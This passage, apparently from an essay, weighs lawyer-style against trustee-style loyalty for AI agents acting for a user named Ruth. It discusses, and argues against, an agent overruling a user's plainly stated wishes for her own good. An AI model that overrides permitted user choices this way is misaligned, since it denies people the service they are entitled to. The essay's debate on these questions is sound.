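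A bigger difficulty for AI agents is deciding what loyalty should mean. A lawyer has to follow a client's wishes even when they look like a mistake, but a trustee can refuse to buy a teenage orphan a sports car and spend the money on education instead. The article prefers the trustee's kind of loyalty for digital services, because most users are at a disadvantage and their wishes are often hard to discern. That makes sense for a social media feed, where the company has to guess what people want, but Ruth tells her agent what she wants in plain words. A company allowed to overrule her for her own good could also stop her from moving to a provider it considers less safe, which is the control she was trying to escape. The lawyer's kind of loyalty, combined with a ban on self-dealing, seems a better fit for agents.

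An agent's obedience also needs a limit, because its actions affect other people. Lawyers may not help a client commit fraud, and a similar rule for agents would cover clear cases, such as an order to break into a hospital's computers. It wouldn't determine what a loyal agent should do when Ruth asks it to book tables at five restaurants and cancel four of them an hour before dinner.
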